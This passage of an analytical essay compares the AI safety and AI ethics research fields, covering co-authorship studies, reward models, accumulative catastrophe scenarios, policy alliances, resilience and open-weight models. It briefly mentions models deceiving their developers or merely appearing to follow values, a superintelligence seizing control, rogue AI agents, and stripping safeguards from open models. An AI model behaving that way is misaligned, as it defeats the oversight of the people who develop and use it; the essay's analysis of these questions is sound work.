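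The separation may have a simpler explanation, which is that the two fields study different things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that research on working conditions was much more common in ethics, while safety researchers did almost all the work on tracing the internal circuits of neural networks. A sociologist who interviews data labellers and an engineer who studies circuits may have no paper to write together, even if they get on well. Neither study compared safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and machine translation, so it isn't known whether the separation between safety and ethics is unusual.

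Contact is not necessarily friendly either. Émile Torres, now one of the harshest critics of the safety movement, told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movements behind AI safety, much of that time on safety itself, before turning to AI ethics. This could count as confrontation in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores, but such a person would appear as a link between the fields on a map of co-authors.

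Roytburg and Miller argue that the divide damages policy because each field gives governments an incomplete picture. They say, for example, that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 largely neglected bias and fairness. But that edition did cover bias, and its omission from the 2026 edition was deliberate.

A collection of errors that someone from the other field would have caught would be stronger evidence that working separately does harm than any count of co-authors. Google DeepMind may have made such an error when it reported the wrong half of a bias benchmark as a safety result, since a fairness researcher would probably have noticed.

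The separation between the fields is somewhat reassuring about crowding out. If safety and ethics drew on entirely different people, more safety funding could not take researchers away from ethics. It could draw away the 2,328 mixed authors, who have published on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller's data are public, so anyone could check whether these authors moved towards safety after 2023. Interviews could then establish whether they moved because of the funding, because they changed their minds about the danger, or because they found a more interesting problem.

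## Where can the two agendas be pursued together, and where do they conflict?

People who think that AI safety and AI ethics support each other make three main claims:

- Opaque models, weak accountability and concentrated power cause both kinds of harm.
- Audits, incident reports, access for outside researchers and legal liability can reduce both.
- Present harms can build up until they cause a catastrophe.

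Any of these could be true without the others. For example, two diseases can have the same cause but need different treatments, and one drug can treat two unrelated diseases.

### Shared causes

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven risks that both fields study: models that nobody can interpret, systems built to the wrong specification, unreliable benchmarks, inadequate governance, secrecy about data, malicious use, and conditions that change after a model is trained. One of the two researchers classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the labels independently, so the list is only a rough guide.

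Opaque models are a problem for both fields, but the two often need different remedies. When a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant wants a reason she can act on, such as an income £2,000 below the threshold. A safety researcher who suspects a model of deceiving its developers wants to trace the internal process behind a particular answer. Each explanation would be of little use to the other person. Some methods serve both fields. Ethics researchers use autoencoders, networks that turn complicated data into a simpler set of features, to find bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to find recognisable concepts inside language models.

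The fields are closer on how models perform when conditions change. A model trained on patients in one city may make more mistakes in another. Safety researchers tend to measure how much overall performance falls, while ethics researchers ask which patients are affected. Researchers can study both in one experiment if they report the errors by group.

Reliance on the same few models can also cause both kinds of harm, though only six of the 163 papers that engaged with or combined the two fields dealt with the collective safety of many AI systems. Suppose ten employers each have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is

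0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about one in 170,000. If all ten use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 30 per cent. For the same reason, one hidden flaw could make many AI agents fail at once.

The argument about concentrated power is more political. Shortly before the first open letter of 2023, Deogin (2023) told effective altruists in *We are fighting a shared battle* that it hardly mattered whether language models were "stochastic parrots" or close to superintelligence, because either way a few companies were taking risks on everyone's behalf with almost no oversight. Deogin called for a broad coalition to restrain them.

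*The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (2023) makes a related argument from the ethics side. It describes American police using facial recognition to identify Black people who were protesting against police violence. A more accurate system would lead to fewer mistaken arrests but would also identify more protesters. Some safety organisations have taken an interest in corporate power too. FAR.AI, a safety research group, hosted Ali's talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*. Ali noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market, and proposed rules like those governments once imposed on railways, including a duty not to discriminate between customers.

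But some dangers come from too many people having access to a powerful tool, rather than from concentrated power. A terrorist using AI to make a pathogen is one example. Wider access to AI would weaken AI companies and make this danger worse.

### Value alignment

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields meet most directly on the problem of aligning AI with human values. Safety researchers helped to develop a common method for this, which trains a model on people's preferences. The model writes two answers to a question, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second program called a reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that

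probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Suppose someone asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after elderly parents, and raters compare answer A, which favours the job, with answer B, which favours the parents. If 60 per cent of the raters prefer A, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41. A model trained only for the highest score will then always give answer A, and the view of the other 40 per cent will disappear from its answers. Raters in another country might prefer B by the same margin, and a model trained on their ratings in the same way would always give answer B. In practice, developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so some variety may survive, but not necessarily in proportion to the raters' views.

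The method works as designed in both countries, so better engineering can't settle who should choose the raters. Ethics researchers study this question and how to find out what different people value. A developer might let each user choose, ask a citizens' assembly to write principles, or train the model to present both views. Following the majority is not always acceptable, because most raters might prefer an answer that demeans a minority.

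Reward models were a topic in around a quarter of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as bridging, three-eighths of the confrontational papers, and only a tenth of the disengaged ones. Some of the confrontational papers question whether contested values can be combined into a single target.

Giving a model good values is the best example of why the two agendas need each other. Choosing those values carefully is of little use if the model only appears to follow them, and a perfectly obedient model will serve whoever controls it, even if their aims are harmful.

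### Shared tools

The same policy tools can often deal with very different harms.

| Tool | A biased hiring model | A model that could help make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Compares how often the model selects each group | Tests what help the model gives and whether its safeguards hold |
| Incident reporting | Brings together complaints that reveal a pattern | Warns other developers about a near miss |
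| Access for outside researchers | Lets them submit fictitious applications | Lets them look for ways round the safeguards |
| Liability | Compensates rejected applicants | Gives the company a reason to take precautions |

Access for researchers serves both agendas particularly well. A company might close a researcher's account for submitting thousands of fictitious job applications, or for repeatedly asking about viruses. A safe harbour, a promise not to punish testing done in good faith, would protect both kinds of testing. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list safe harbours, transparency and auditing as policies that people with very different views of AI support in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They add that the US federal government has not yet taken concrete action on any of them.

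Incident reporting depends more on its legal definition, because a law that covers only deaths and serious damage would miss the hiring model.

Liability works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth £500 billion releases a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing £10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is only £0.5 billion. That gives it too little reason to be careful. The same company could probably afford to compensate every applicant whom a biased hiring model rejected, but those applicants may never learn that they have a claim.

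Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A filter might, for example, mistake a minority dialect for abuse. They also cite a proof that making a system both private and robust against attack is harder than achieving either alone. They want the two fields to study such conflicts together, including who bears the harm.

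So far, safety researchers have done more than ethics researchers to connect the fields on public oversight. Among papers classed as bridging, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed it, compared with one of the 21 from ethics. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discussed it. These numbers are small, but ethics researchers seem to raise oversight more often when criticising safety than when trying to work with it.

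### Whether small harms can add up to a catastrophe

Accounts of existential risk from AI usually describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative hypothesis as an alternative, in which smaller harms gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

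Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids. People who know they may be under surveillance stop speaking freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread among people who no longer trust what they are told, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy at home to cooperate.

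The argument depends on whether the damage outpaces repair. Suppose a society can survive a shock of up to 100 units. Each year, harm from AI lowers that limit by 5 units and repairs raise it by 3. After t years, the limit is

100 − (5 − 3)t

A shock of 70 units, which the society could easily have survived at the start, would destroy it at any time after year 15. But if people respond to the damage by increasing repairs to 5 units a year, the limit stays at 100.

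Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh leaves out this kind of response. In Jedlička's reading, Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, organise and change course, as they have with earlier technologies.

This criticism is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh draws the decline as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries, and leaves open when corrective feedback would stop being enough. She also points out that resistance can backfire, for example when protests against surveillance lead a government to increase it. But she doesn't explain why the recoveries would keep falling short, and without that explanation, the collapse is only a possibility. Jedlička's alternative isn't entirely reassuring either,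 because he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict such a complicated process, and answers that governments should monitor it for early warnings, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. This monitoring would require knowing roughly where the dangerous thresholds lie, a problem she leaves for later research.

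Other accounts of gradual catastrophe make social policy part of the solution. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, until institutions no longer serve human interests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use to mass unemployment and then to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. Economists and ethics researchers know more about this than most specialists in reward models.

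Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, however, so accumulation doesn't make every ethical problem a safety problem. Her scenario includes discriminatory profiling but leaves out AI's environmental harms. A funder who valued ethics only as protection against collapse would probably support work on propaganda, fraud and cyberattacks before work on hiring, even though an unfair rejection matters to the applicant whether or not civilisation is stable. AISI's choice of social subjects looks much like this funder's.

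### Attempts at an alliance

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024, is the most direct attempt to bring the communities together. Its president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit. Participants included Margaret Mitchell, who had objected to the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published it. Evi Micha presented an approach to alignment based on social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

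The association ended the conference with a ten-point appeal that included binding safety standards and more public money for research. Days later, Britain and the United States refused to sign even the summit's non-binding declaration. Holding a conference together also may not lead to joint research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the two groups can attend parallel sessions at the same event and still talk past each other.

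An alliance over American state laws had more immediate results. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban threatened Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as well as bills on catastrophic risk in California and New York. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, and the Future of Life Institute both opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

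The two camps can't take all the credit for defeating the ban, because child-safety campaigners and state officials from both parties opposed it too. Opposing the ban was also easier than writing a law would have been, because each camp could defend the laws it cared about without agreeing on priorities. The victory was incomplete, since in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

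Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* had called for such an alliance in 2024. The writer, who belongs to the safety community, argued that the quarrel helped technology companies avoid regulation. Meta had 30 lobbyists working on AI in the United States. In Europe, two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, had urged people to focus on current problems rather than "speculative future risks". The writer suspected that Meta was encouraging a useful division among its critics.

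Later events support the advice to cooperate. Both safety and ethics lost influence in Washington in 2025, and the Senate vote showed that the industry's critics could win when they agreed. Industry lobbying has also grown. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

There is less evidence that the quarrel itself has prevented regulation. Clegg used present harms to play down future ones, while Kayser-Bril accuses AI companies of doing the reverse. Companies may emphasise whichever danger would cost them less to address. The industry is also less united than the article suggests, since Anthropic's chief executive opposed the ten-year ban. When a broad AI bill appeared in Congress in June 2026, labour and civil society groups had their own objections to it.

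### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly into either camp. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They predict that the largest economic effects will take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and organisations then have to change how they work. If AI is normal in this sense, they argue, then bias, worse working conditions, inequality and the concentration of power are more important than superintelligence.

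Kapoor and Narayanan take catastrophic misuse of AI seriously, but their main defence against it is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The alternative is nonproliferation, keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. This was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known. In their 2026 essay, they recommend paying people to find software flaws in hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

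In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan counted a free press and fair labour markets as part of resilience. This view is broader than the British government's, which concentrates on dependence, crime and shocks to infrastructure, and it covers more of what ethics researchers study. Narayanan also warned that many proposed defences against superintelligence would make society less resilient by concentrating power in companies and governments.

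In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, rejects the forecast that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The disagreement about the pace of AI has since narrowed somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research. They acknowledged rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, but reported that expert reviewers had rejected papers that leading AI agents produced in a test of open-ended research.

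Kapoor and colleagues announced a non-profit called STABL, which will study how institutions can adapt to advanced AI. They call resilience the most neglected defence and criticise two common attitudes. Some people, including some critics of the industry, believe that superintelligence would overcome every human obstacle, and these critics therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to limit the use of AI, even where it would help. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Many safety campaigners hold something like the first view, and some ethics campaigners hold something like the second.

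Resilience could appeal to both camps because they can support it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better protected against both teenage hackers and rogue AI agents. But resilience offers little to someone who needs to challenge a biased decision, and it may not be enough against the kind of system many safety researchers fear, one that can defeat every defence. Resilience is also politically difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

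### Dividing a budget under uncertainty

Even if the agendas share many problems, a funder will have to choose between projects that serve only one of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that workplace management and facial recognition were almost exclusively ethics topics, while hidden backdoors and self-improving AI were safety topics.

Suppose £1 million would repair a hospital algorithm and save five lives. The same money could go towards preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people. It would save as many lives, on average, if it lowered the chance of the disaster by

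5 ÷ 1,000,000,000

or one in 200 million. Many safety researchers would say that any decent project does better than that. A sceptic can reply that nobody can be sure the project would lower the risk at all, since safety research can make powerful AI easier to sell. The calculation counts only people alive today, so rejecting longtermism won't end the argument.

Opinions about the danger differ widely. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts that people could misuse ordinary AI to cause mass death, but considers extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely and wants public debate to focus on problems that already exist. New evidence might settle this part of the disagreement, but it can't settle whether a funder should weigh justice for a known victim against lives saved on average. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to develop a shared vocabulary that separates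 factual disputes from conflicts over values.

The same uncertainty affects regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They don't rule out extraordinary measures but think such measures need a stronger justification. This standard is especially hard for safety advocates to meet, because no one can conclusively demonstrate a catastrophe before it happens. But ethics campaigners also ask for precaution, for instance when they want a benefits office to test software for bias before using it.

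### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can run and modify the model on their own computers. Safety researchers worry about misuse because users can train away the model's safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Many ethics researchers see advantages in open weights because outsiders can study the model without the company's permission and poorer users don't have to pay for access.

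Openness was the only one of 15 themes on which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a significant difference in how papers treated the other field. Some papers discussed it mainly as a source of misuse and favoured releasing models in stages. Others focused on who controls AI and who can afford it. One argued that open weights protect users if a company changes its strategy, and another argued that charging too much for access could be a form of colonialism.

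Both sides could cite AISI's persuasion experiments, because a small open model that persuades nearly as well as a large one reduces dependence on big companies but also helps fraudsters.

A California bill on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, divided people who agreed that AI needed regulation. Mozilla had signed the letter complaining that the Bletchley summit neglected present harms, but it raised concerns about the bill's effect on open-source AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

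Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would achieve little, because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Enforcing a ban would require licences for new models and perhaps limits on what researchers could publish. But when they discuss testing models before release, they acknowledge that a few months could be valuable if defenders used the time to repair weaknesses. Staged release is a possible compromise, but if the company decides which researchers get early access, it can choose its own critics and so keeps much of the power that ethics researchers object to.

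### Whether to build some systems at all

Both fields include people who think companies should not build certain systems, however well tested. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, in *How AI Fails Us*, oppose the goal of autonomous machines that outperform people in more and more areas, because it concentrates money and decisions in an engineering elite. They prefer technology that helps people create and cooperate. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also rejects general AI as the main aim of research, and notes that researchers dispute what both "intelligence" and "generality" mean.

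Their conclusion resembles that of safety advocates who want to halt work on superintelligence, but the two groups would often prohibit different things. For example, a ban on facial recognition would not slow the race to superintelligence, and police could still use the technology under a limit on the computing power used to train models.

People who want to stop general AI also disagree with researchers who are trying to make it safe. If nobody should build such systems, safety research may do harm by making them more acceptable. Training on human preferences, for example, helped turn language models into popular commercial products. But companies may build the systems anyway, and abandoning the research would then leave them more dangerous. Safety researchers disagree about this among themselves as much as they do with ethics researchers.

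### The case for separate fields

Roytburg and Miller argue that safety and ethics can and should become more integrated, with shared research programmes and venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more narrowly recommend that researchers work together on shared problems without a "forced synthesis" of the two communities.

They also see some value in confronting, ignoring or simply coexisting with a neighbouring field. Confrontation can reveal whose evidence counts and who decides what "real" safety work is. Researchers who ignore the quarrel can get on with technical work and may protect their funding from political fights. Groups that coexist can form a coalition when dealing with a regulator without resolving their deeper differences.

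The recent history of safety research supports this view. Bo and colleagues write that the field expanded into technical governance and system safety in response to critics who said it neglected complex effects on society. Those critics might have been less outspoken if they had shared a department and a budget with the researchers they criticised. Sharing an institution doesn't necessarily protect the weaker subject either. The British government, for example, removed bias from AISI's remit.

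When safety and ethics are separate fields, researchers in both may overlook some problems. If one team handles fairness and another handles dangerous requests, both may fail to notice that a filter for bomb-making questions blocks harmless messages in one dialect more often than in another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint exercises in which researchers from both fields try to make the same system fail, and organised debates on questions where those researchers expect to keep disagreeing.
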